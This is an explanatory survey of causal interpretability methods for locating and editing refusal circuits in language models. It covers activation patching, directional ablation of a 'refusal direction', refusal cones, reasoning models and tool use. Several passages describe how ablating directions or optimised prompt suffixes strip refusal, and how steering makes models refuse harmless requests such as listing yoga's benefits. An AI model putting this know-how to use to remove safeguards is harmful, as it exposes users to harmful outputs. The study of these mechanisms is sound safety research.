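# Causal methods for locating and editing safety-relevant circuits in language models

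## Components, behaviours and interventions: the background

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers usually train these models further to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests, but nobody chooses which internal parts will produce that behaviour. Causal methods for locating circuits are experiments on those parts. A researcher changes the output of one or a few parts, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the model's tendency to refuse changes. Once there is evidence that certain parts produce a behaviour, a researcher can edit the model by strengthening or removing them, then test how the edit affects the whole model. Most of these methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,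 2026) surveys the field.

### The parts of the model

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position carries one running vector, the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to this vector. Write $h_{\ell-1}$ for the residual stream that enters layer $\ell$. The layer has two halves, an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and it updates the stream as follows:

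$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The equation leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, that comes before each half. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, break both additions down further, into one term for each attention head $i$ and one for each neuron $j$:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_\ell = \sum_i W_{\ell,i}\, z_{\ell,i}, \qquad \mathrm{MLP}_\ell = \sum_j a_{\ell,j}\, w_{\ell,j}$$

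An attention head moves information between token positions. It assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, forms a weighted mixture $z$ of what it extracts from them, multiplies $z$ by its own matrix $W$, and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP neuron works at a single position. It computes one number, its activation $a$, from the stream there and adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the stream. A component here is anything that writes to the residual stream, whether an attention head, an MLP neuron, or a whole attention or MLP layer. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

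Every update is an addition, so the final residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the components wrote. This makes it possible to describe one component's contribution separately. But the contributions are not independent, because later components compute their output from a stream that earlier ones have changed. Removing one write therefore changes later ones. The search is also large. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, had 1,152 attention heads to screen in Qwen3-8B, an open model of modest size, and a search at the level of neurons can start from about a million candidates.

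### How post-training produces refusal

A model that has only learned to continue text has no strong tendency to refuse. Developers add one in post-training, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a training mix with about 5% refusals is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Preference learning often follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to score answers from human comparisons, and the language model then trains towards higher scores; direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the second model. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) formalises the effect on harmful prompts as an increase in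 the probability of refusing phrases such as "I cannot". Researchers can therefore measure the tendency to refuse from the model's scores for the first answer token, before it has written anything.

Models with similar refusal behaviour can differ internally. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open base models to refuse, using three methods on each: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about why a request is harmful, and a preference method called ORPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful prompts that got past the model on one benchmark fell from 65.5% to 34.3%, 6.7% and 1.2% respectively. All three versions also refused far more harmless prompts than the base model. In all three base models, training on reasoning gave refusal a different internal signature from the other two methods. The ORPO models were trained on a different selection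 of safety examples, so the method was not the only difference. Even so, we can infer little from a refusal rate about which components are involved.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A common way to study a model's internals is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as harmfulness, from the model's activations. An accurate probe proves that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, because a representation may hold information by coincidence, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

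Several studies have found a gap between what probes can detect in a model and what determines its output. Frank compared four models on politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Probes detected the sensitivity in all four with 94 to 99% accuracy, yet one model answered with propaganda in 94% of cases and another answered accurately in 88%, so detection cannot by itself explain the response. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer in 74% of trials where the model had just given a wrong one. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations changed the count, although probes could read little from them.

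An intervention can directly test whether a model uses the information a probe reads from its activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, began with a probe that reads truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B and split the activations into thousands of learned features. Some features mattered only for the probe's reading, while others also mattered for the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing 16 of the shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's reading. When the team chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features.

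An intervention on a network works like a clinical trial, with one advantage that Vig and colleagues stress. A researcher can run the same network on the same input twice, make a single change between the runs, and attribute any difference in output to that change, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The experiment does not establish what the changed activation means. It may carry the property under study or only some signal that later components need.

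### Two heads and one score

A toy model can define the main terms. It has two heads, A and B, and one output score, S, which is the score of a refusing first token minus the score of a complying one. The model refuses when S is positive. The experimenter uses a matched pair of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that are otherwise as similar as possible. On the harmful prompt, A adds 8 to S and B adds 3. On the harmless prompt, A adds 0 and B adds 1. The rest of the network always contributes −5. S is therefore 6 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one, and the effect to explain is the gap of 10.

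A *knockout* sets a component's output to zero, or to a neutral value such as its average over many prompts. Setting B to zero on the harmful prompt lowers S from 6 to 3. *Activation patching*, also called interchange, replaces the output with the component's value from the other run of the pair. This changes B's output from 3 to 1, so S falls only to 4. The two results differ because B adds one point on both prompts, which is unrelated to harmfulness. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching because it isolates the difference between the two prompts. Patching also tends to keep the network closer to states that occur in normal use.

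*Necessity* is how much of the effect disappears when a component loses its contribution. Patching A's harmless value into the harmful run takes S from 6 to −2, a drop of 8 out of 10, so A's necessity is 80%. *Sufficiency* is how much of the effect appears when the experimenter supplies that contribution alone. Patching A's harmful value into the harmless run lifts S from −4 to 4, which is again 80%. In symbols, with $S_{+}$ and $S_{-}$ for the scores on the harmful and harmless prompts:

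$$\text{necessity}(A) = \frac{S_{+} - S_{+}[A \leftarrow A_{-}]}{S_{+} - S_{-}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency}(A) = \frac{S_{-}[A \leftarrow A_{+}] - S_{-}}{S_{+} - S_{-}}$$

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that a researcher claims carry out a behaviour together. Here A and B make up the whole circuit, and A alone reproduces 80% of the effect. Barez and colleagues say that real circuits typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

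The two measures agree in this toy model only because its heads' contributions add up. The table compares it with three other wirings that give the same scores on the two original prompts. In these three, the two heads together contribute 10 on the harmful prompt and 0 on the harmless one, and the rest of the network always contributes −4. The wirings differ in how much of the 10 one head can contribute without the other.

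| Wiring | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Harmful, A patched | Harmful, B patched | Harmful, both patched | Harmless, A supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads add up | 6 | −4 | −2 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Either head is enough | 6 | −4 | 6 | 6 | −4 | 6 |
| Both heads are needed | 6 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| B backs up A | 6 | −4 | 3 | 6 | −4 | 6 |

Where either head is enough to produce the full refusal, patching only A or only B changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. This *redundancy* shows only when the experimenter patches both heads together or supplies one on its own. Where both heads are needed, patching either one abolishes refusal, but supplying only A to the harmless run has no effect, so that test misses A's role. In the backup wiring, B is inactive until A fails and then contributes 7, so A's measured necessity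 is 30% even though A was producing the whole effect. The 7 is based on a study of self-repair, cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, in which backup components made up for about 70% of the loss.

Safety training leaves redundancy of this kind in real models. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten models that accept both text and images for neurons that drive the refusal of harmful text. They ran three rounds of search, silencing the neurons they found after each round before searching again. In one model, the rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found between 38% and 78% of the eventual total, so a study that stops after one round may miss more than half of the relevant neurons.

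Single components in real models also have far smaller effects than A has in the toy. The head that Frank proposes as the trigger for refusal in Qwen3-8B has a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. A head with such low scores can still be important, since knocking this one out weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested.

### Where the methods came from

These techniques predate their use on safety. In 2020 Vig and colleagues brought causal mediation analysis to language models from statistics, where it is used to separate a treatment's direct effect from effects that pass through an intermediate step. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, treating single neurons and attention heads as the intermediate steps. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties from a model's representations and found that a probe's accuracy on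 a property does not correlate with the property's importance to the task. In 2022 Meng and colleagues traced factual recall by corrupting the input with noise, then restoring activations to see which ones brought back the right answer, such as "Rome" for "The Colosseum is in". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) then described a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that identifies who receives something in a sentence.

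Researchers began applying these methods to safety in 2024, on models that are now old. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) patched between two models instead of two prompts, copying activations from a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training as the latter generated text. Patching about 20,000 neurons, 3 to 6% of the total depending on the model, restored over 90% of the safety gain, while patching as many random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Zhou and colleagues studied attention heads. In Llama-2-7b-chat, disabling the single most influential head, chosen separately for each harmful request, raised the share of harmful answers from 4% to 64%. By 2025 researchers were editing small sets of such heads to strengthen refusal.

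### Why location matters

Barez and colleagues observe that output tests can confirm that a behaviour is present but not that it is absent, because the tests may not include the prompt that would trigger it. A map of the responsible components gives auditors a second line of evidence, provided the map is right and reasonably complete.

Repair is the more immediate use of these methods. Chu and colleagues located heads that respond to harmful words, along with neurons and heads that promote refusal, and strengthened their outputs to the residual stream without retraining the models. Across six models, the share of safe responses under one type of attack rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7%. Locating the right components does not guarantee a good edit, though. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can work in one setting and fail in another,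 partly because other components compensate.

Compensation also makes it harder to show that a developer has removed a behaviour. An edit may disable the main route but leave a backup intact, and a short test may not activate the backup. When Li and colleagues silenced every text-safety neuron from all three rounds, refusal of direct harmful requests fell by 87 percentage points in one model but only 8 in another. Whatever produces most of the second model's refusals was still in place.

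## The baseline method: removing a single direction

The experiments described so far changed particular neurons or heads. A simpler method leaves every component in place and removes one direction from the residual stream, regardless of which components wrote it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) used this method to suppress refusal in 13 chat models with little effect on most other abilities. Researchers who later claim to have located a refusal circuit have to explain something that this method does not.

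### From two averages to a direction

The method starts from two sets of prompts, 128 harmful and 128 harmless in the original study. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream at a given layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, and averages the recordings within each set. Subtracting the harmless average $\nu$ from the harmful average $\mu$ gives the *difference in means*:

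$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \mu_i^{(\ell)} - \nu_i^{(\ell)}$$

Averaging cancels much of the variation between individual prompts, such as topic and wording, and keeps the overall differences between the two sets. These can include unintended differences, for instance if the harmful prompts also tend to be blunter commands. Arditi and colleagues recorded activations at the few fixed formatting tokens between the user's request and the model's answer, when the model has processed the whole request but has not started to answer.

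*Directional ablation* removes the part of an activation $x$ that lies along $r$. With $\hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert$, the same direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is:

$$x' = x - \hat r(\hat r^\top x)$$

The product $\hat r^\top x$ is a single number, the distance that $x$ extends along the direction. Multiplying it by $\hat r$ gives a vector, which the formula subtracts from $x$.

Suppose the residual stream held only three numbers, with an average of (4, 2, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 2, 1) on harmless ones. Then $r$ = (3, 0, 4), its length is 5, and $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). For a harmful prompt with the activation (5, 2, 5):

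$$\hat r^\top x = 0.6\cdot 5 + 0\cdot 2 + 0.8\cdot 5 = 7$$

$$x' = (5, 2, 5) - 7\,(0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.8,\ 2,\ -0.6)$$

The second number stays the same because the two averages are equal in that position. The new activation's component along $\hat r$ is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

A harmless prompt with the activation (1, 3, 0.5) has a value of 1 along the direction, and ablation sets that to 0 as well. In the terms of the previous section, ablation is a knockout because it sets the value to 0 for every prompt, whereas a patch would give the harmful prompt a harmless prompt's value, which averages 1.4 in this example. A later component could add the direction back, so Arditi and colleagues repeat the projection at every layer and token position.

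The converse test adds $r$ to the activations of a harmless prompt at one layer. In the example, (1, 3, 0.5) becomes (4, 3, 4.5), and the reading rises from 1 to 6, close to the harmful average of 6.4. If the model then refuses the harmless request, adding $r$ is sufficient to cause refusal. Subtracting $r$ also weakens refusal, but it would push the harmless prompt's reading from 1 to −4, far outside the normal range. Shifts like this make real models predict text less accurately. When Llama-3 8B predicted text it had written in answer to harmless requests, its average error rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction.

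### Choosing one candidate

Each combination of layer and token position gives its own difference in means, so the researcher has to choose one. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind, using the probabilities of the first answer token instead of full answers. They added up the probabilities of the tokens that typically open a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", and converted the total $P$ into log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. A value of zero means that a refusing and a non-refusing start are equally likely.

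They picked the candidate whose removal lowered this number most on harmful prompts, provided it passed three checks. Adding the candidate had to raise the average for harmless prompts above zero. Removing it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged. The candidate also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may represent a particular output word. For example, removing the direction for "I" would prevent the usual refusal phrase without changing whatever leads the model to refuse. To test further for this problem, they confirmed that Llama-3 8B could still produce its standard refusal sentences after the edit.

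The chosen directions passed the sufficiency check by very different margins. Adding the direction raised the average log-odds of a response starting with a refusal on harmless prompts to 7.68 in Llama-3 8B but only to 0.13, barely above even odds, in Llama-3 70B. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof, not a study of the best way to extract a direction.

### Results in 13 chat models

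The models came from five open families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. All are now several generations old. The team tested ablation on 100 harmful requests and addition on 100 harmless ones, none of which had been used to choose the direction. They scored each answer twice, once by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once by using a separate model to classify the content as safe or unsafe.

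Ablating the direction lowered Llama-3 8B's refusal rate from 95% to 1% and its share of safe answers from 97% to 15%. The two scores differ because an answer can be safe without being a refusal. For example, when an edited Llama-3 70B was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, its answer began with an offer to help but then explained that the Earth is round. Adding the direction had the opposite effect. It made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that the information could be dangerous.

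A second test showed that a system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before the user's message, can still prevent most harmful answers from Llama-2 after the direction is removed. On 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers in 79.9% of cases without a system prompt, but in 22.6% with its default prompt, which asks for safe answers. For Llama-2 70B, the rate fell from 62.9% to 4.4%. The system prompt had little effect on Qwen 7B (74.8% without it, 79.2% with it), and giving Qwen Llama-2's prompt also made little difference. In Llama-2, the prompt therefore acts on something that the projection does not remove.

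To measure the effect on general ability, Arditi and colleagues built the same projection into the models' weights, which is mathematically equivalent, and ran standard benchmarks. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after this change for the largest model of each family and for Qwen 7B, whose accuracy in mathematics fell the most.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) |
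|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Excluding TruthfulQA, the average loss was under one point, and most differences were too small to distinguish from noise. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The team attributes this to the benchmark's questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a model's caution affects its answer. When asked why the government hides the truth about alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version speculated about the government's motives. The edit therefore affects more than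 refusal, though its effect on ordinary tasks is small.

### What the result leaves open

In these models and on these prompts, refusal depends on the chosen direction. Removing the direction largely eliminates refusal, and adding it causes the models to refuse. The evidence is strong because it covers both tests and five model families. But the experiment acts on the sum of everything in the residual stream, so it does not identify the components that write the direction or the later ones that respond to it.

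A successful ablation also does not prove that the direction is the only one that matters. In the toy model of the previous section, refusal needed both heads, so knocking out either one abolished it. Directions can behave in the same way, so others may matter just as much. Arditi and colleagues also note that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead. In four models, they found that the direction already responded to harmful prompts in the base version, before any training to refuse. Safety training may therefore have attached refusal to an existing representation.

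### Several directions, or several routes to one

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other refusal directions in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used optimisation, rather than averaging activations, to find vectors that met two requirements. Adding more of the vector had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to end refusal of harmful prompts without changing answers to harmless ones.

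The search found whole regions of such vectors. The team describes them as cones, which consist of every mixture of a few perpendicular basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with weights that are not negative:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

A cone with two basis vectors is a wedge, and any direction inside it should affect refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the sampled directions had little effect as the dimension grew. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones of higher dimension.

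A five-dimensional cone does not imply five separate mechanisms. Its basis vectors are perpendicular, so removing one from the activations does not immediately change their components along the others. But later layers compute from the altered residual stream, and this can change those components. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, yet ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They proposed a stricter criterion, *representational independence*: ablating either direction must not change how closely the model's activations align with the other at any layer.

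Several directions approximately met this criterion and weakened refusal more than random vectors did, though each new one had less effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating each additional independent direction reduced refusal further. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not produce this further reduction, which suggests that they were versions of a single signal.

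This contradicts the idea that refusal occupies one dimension, but not the original experimental result, since ablating the difference in means still works. It is also unclear how distinct the new directions are, because the search trained all of them towards the same target answers, which the team had generated using the difference in means. The team acknowledges that shared targets may keep the method from finding fully separate mechanisms. An optimiser can also find vectors that affect a model without being part of its normal operation. To test for this, the team optimised text appended to harmful prompts to both suppress one of the independent directions and elicit compliance. The text weakened the direction, and the prompts got past refusal 36% of the time. This shows that a prompt can affect the direction, but not how much of the compliance came from suppressing it, because the team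 also optimised the text for compliance directly.

In the same study, ablation lowered TruthfulQA accuracy across the seven models by an average of 5.6 points with the difference in means and 3.1 points with the optimised direction. Part of the drop in accuracy in such experiments therefore comes from other information that the two averages pick up, not from the loss of refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, asked whether models refuse different kinds of requests in different ways. They built 11 sets of prompts that call for some form of non-compliance. Some sets contain harmful requests. In others, the prompts ask for abilities the model lacks, treat it as a person or leave out necessary information. One set contains harmless requests that look dangerous. For each set, they computed the difference in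 means between 32 of its prompts and 32 ordinary ones, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B.

In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), and several pairs were close to 0. Ten of the 11 directions were calculated with the same pool of ordinary prompts, which if anything makes them look more alike, so the differences are probably real. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

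Adding each direction nevertheless had almost the same effect on refusal rates. Half of the 200 test prompts were harmful, and by design the unmodified models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Steering Gemma raised refusal to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on harmless ones. Rates this close to 100% would hide most differences between directions, although Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower steering strengths. The manner of refusing did vary. The direction from prompts that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

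Ablation separated the directions more clearly. The next table shows the share of previously refused prompts, pooled across categories, that each model stopped refusing.

| Ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (range over 11) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Ablating a direction derived from one kind of refusal rarely removes the other kinds, but a direction derived from a mixture removes most of them. Joad and colleagues write that ablating the direction from their core safety set makes refusal collapse in the safety categories, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where it changed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals. The evidence for the mixture's advantage is firmer than the evidence for this collapse.

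Researchers studied refusal using sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. A small set of features responded to all kinds of refusal, and a larger set responded to only one or a few kinds. Adding the ten features most relevant to a category increased refusal in general in Gemma and Llama, while adding random features had much weaker effects.

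These findings limit the original claim more than they contradict it. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful prompts from several datasets, so their average probably captured what many refusals share. A direction computed from a narrow set of prompts can't be expected to cover refusal in general.

### Models that reason before they answer

All 13 original models began their answer straight after the prompt. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which may run to many sentences, and the decision to refuse can form at any point in it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, examined four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and two that DeepSeek distilled, meaning it trained them to imitate a larger model's output.

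They first measured how much the chain of thought affects the outcome. For each prompt, they generated five chains and five answers per chain, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (detailed compliance). In the distilled Llama model, the average spread of scores for one prompt was 0.212, and it fell to 0.108 when the chain was held fixed. In GPT-OSS it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined the outcome. On some prompts, the distilled Llama model's outcome depended on the opening sentence, and of two openings with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to near-total compliance.

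For the ablation test, Yamaguchi and colleagues contrasted prompts a model refused with prompts it answered, all from the same pool of harmful and borderline requests. They computed one direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. The two had low cosine similarity, which is further evidence against a single direction.

Ablation reduced refusal in all four models. Across 487 test prompts, ablating the chain-of-thought direction cut GPT-OSS's refusal rate from 93.4% to 3.5%. But on 24 prompts that every model had consistently refused before ablation, the average score afterward ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction, so many answers still contained little or nothing harmful. The side effects were larger than in the older models. Scores on hard mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their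 original value. When the end-of-prompt direction was ablated, 40% of GPT-OSS's outputs on the 24 prompts never reached an answer, up from 2%, partly because the reasoning got stuck in loops.

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal in reasoning models is harder to separate from general ability with a single direction. Their result limits the claim of minimal damage to the kind of model that Arditi and colleagues tested. How much more damage reasoning models suffer is uncertain, because the benchmarks were harder and the scoring was different. Yamaguchi and colleagues also chose layers by the effect on refusal and the share of coherent, complete answers, without the earlier study's check on predictions for harmless prompts. Since Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the side effects by choosing a better direction, some of the loss in reasoning models may also come from the choice of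 direction.

### Recognising harm and refusing

In the original contrast, the model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so the difference in means could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by reading activations at different token positions. The last token of the user's instruction yields a harmfulness direction, and the formatting tokens after it yield the refusal direction. *HARC* (2026), a study of safety training, uses the same split and computes both directions from one set of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, so that only the position differs.

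The causal evidence comes from steering. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction, models came to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. One of their tests asked for an explicit "No" or "Certainly". According to a reply under *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post about the work, refusal steering gives mixed results without that forced choice because the model sometimes ignores the question and declines to answer, so the separation may be clearest in tests designed to reveal it. The post also reports that a model may judge a request harmless and still refuse it, which would account for some refusals of innocent questions.

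This work is consistent with the effect that Arditi and colleagues measured but narrows its interpretation. A model that stops refusing after ablation may still represent the request as harmful. The position at which researchers compute a direction partly determines whether they find the components that detect harm or those that turn that detection into refusal.

### Refusal during tool use

Models increasingly act through tools, by sending commands to other software. In that setting they can recognize a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it, even when no one has intervened on the model. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful tasks in several formats, with extended reasoning switched off where possible. In the baseline format, the model answered in conversation. In another,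 it could see the relevant tools but had to reply in prose, and in the last, the prompt told it to carry out the task with the tools. The final column of the table compares two harm directions, one computed from conversation and one from tool use.

| Model | Refusal in conversation | Tools visible, reply in prose | Told to use tools | Cosine of harm directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% | 0.54 |
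| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% | 0.26 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% | 0.47 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 0.25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% | 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% | 0.71 |

Refusal fell in every model, and just showing the models the tools caused part of the drop. The models still encoded which tasks were harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues used the harm direction from conversation to rank tool-use prompts, and it placed a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 76% to 91% of the time. But models refused less often when using tools, even at equal readings along that direction. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, the gap was 43 to 98 percentage points.

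The directions also differed between formats. Two estimates from separate halves of one format's data had a cosine of at least 0.94, while estimates from different formats had cosines of 0.22 to 0.71. The size of this difference does not predict the loss of refusal, since Gemma-4-12B has one of the lowest cosines and the smallest loss. The team mostly compared harm directions because the models complied too rarely in conversation to give a reliable refusal direction. Where the team could estimate both, just before the first answer token, the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned. That fits Zhao and colleagues' choice to read harmfulness earlier, at the end of the instruction.

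Neurons showed a similar split. In all seven models except GPT-OSS, which has a different architecture, silencing the neurons most specific to one format weakened that format's harm signal more than silencing the other format's neurons did. Attention heads showed no consistent split. Rodríguez and colleagues also ablated refusal directions at increasing strengths, using prompts that a model refused in both formats. Refusal during tool use disappeared first. They consider this result only suggestive, because a direction may fit one format better than the other.

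Arditi and colleagues made no claim about tools, so these results limit the scope of their finding but don't contradict it. The comparison is imperfect because a classifier model judged the conversations while a program checked for tool calls, and because the prompts could not be worded identically. Even so, a direction or set of neurons found in conversation needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it for a model that uses tools.

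## Building matched prompts and choosing what to measure

The directions in the previous section changed with the prompts researchers contrasted, and the size of their effects depended on how researchers scored refusal. A search for components depends on the same two choices. The prompts determine which differences between two runs the search can detect, and the score determines which effects of an intervention count.

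### What a pair holds constant

An ideal pair would differ only in whether the request is harmful. Real pairs also differ in topic, wording, length or template (the fixed phrasing around the part that changes). A component that responds to one of these differences can look like part of the refusal circuit.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, measured how much these differences matter in common prompt sets. They trained probes that separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions with over 98% accuracy, but a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on the same data. The team then replaced the harmful content and kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became a question about making bread. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these new prompts as harmless. When the team rephrased the harmless versions,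 accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so phrasing had caused most of the errors. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. These results concern probes and do not prove that refusal itself depends on phrasing, but they show that a contrast between two unmatched sets includes differences in phrasing and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness.

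The table lists the main ways to build the comparison run, with the confounds that each removes and leaves.

| Design | Example | Held constant | Still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word swap | Planting a bomb / planting a flower | Template, length, almost all wording | Topic, and the alarming word itself |
| Harmless request on the same topic | Writing malware / containing malware | Topic | Phrasing, often length and template |
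| Harmless request with alarming words | Killing a person / killing a Python process | Some vocabulary | Topic |
| Paired instructions | Same question, with an instruction to flatter or not to flatter | Question and topic | The instruction and its wording |
| Random noise | Noise added to the vectors of key words | Text, length and template | Whether the model's internal state is a normal one |

The bomb and flower pair comes from Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, and Chu and colleagues also use single-word pairs. Changing only one word gives the tightest control over form, but replacing "bomb" with "flower" also changes the topic from explosives to gardening. The two versions must also have the same number of tokens, because patching by position copies the activation at a given token, such as the seventh, from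 one run into the same position in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models cope with damaged inputs, therefore excluded every example whose two versions differed in token count.

Comparing a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic controls for topic, but the two usually need different phrasing. No single design removes every confound, so researchers can combine several. *PatchBench* (2026), which measures the side effects of safety patches, generates ten similar but harmless requests for each harmful one. Five keep its structure and five reuse its alarming words. If a patched model starts to refuse the first group, the patch is responding to the structure, and if it starts to refuse the second, the patch is responding to the words.

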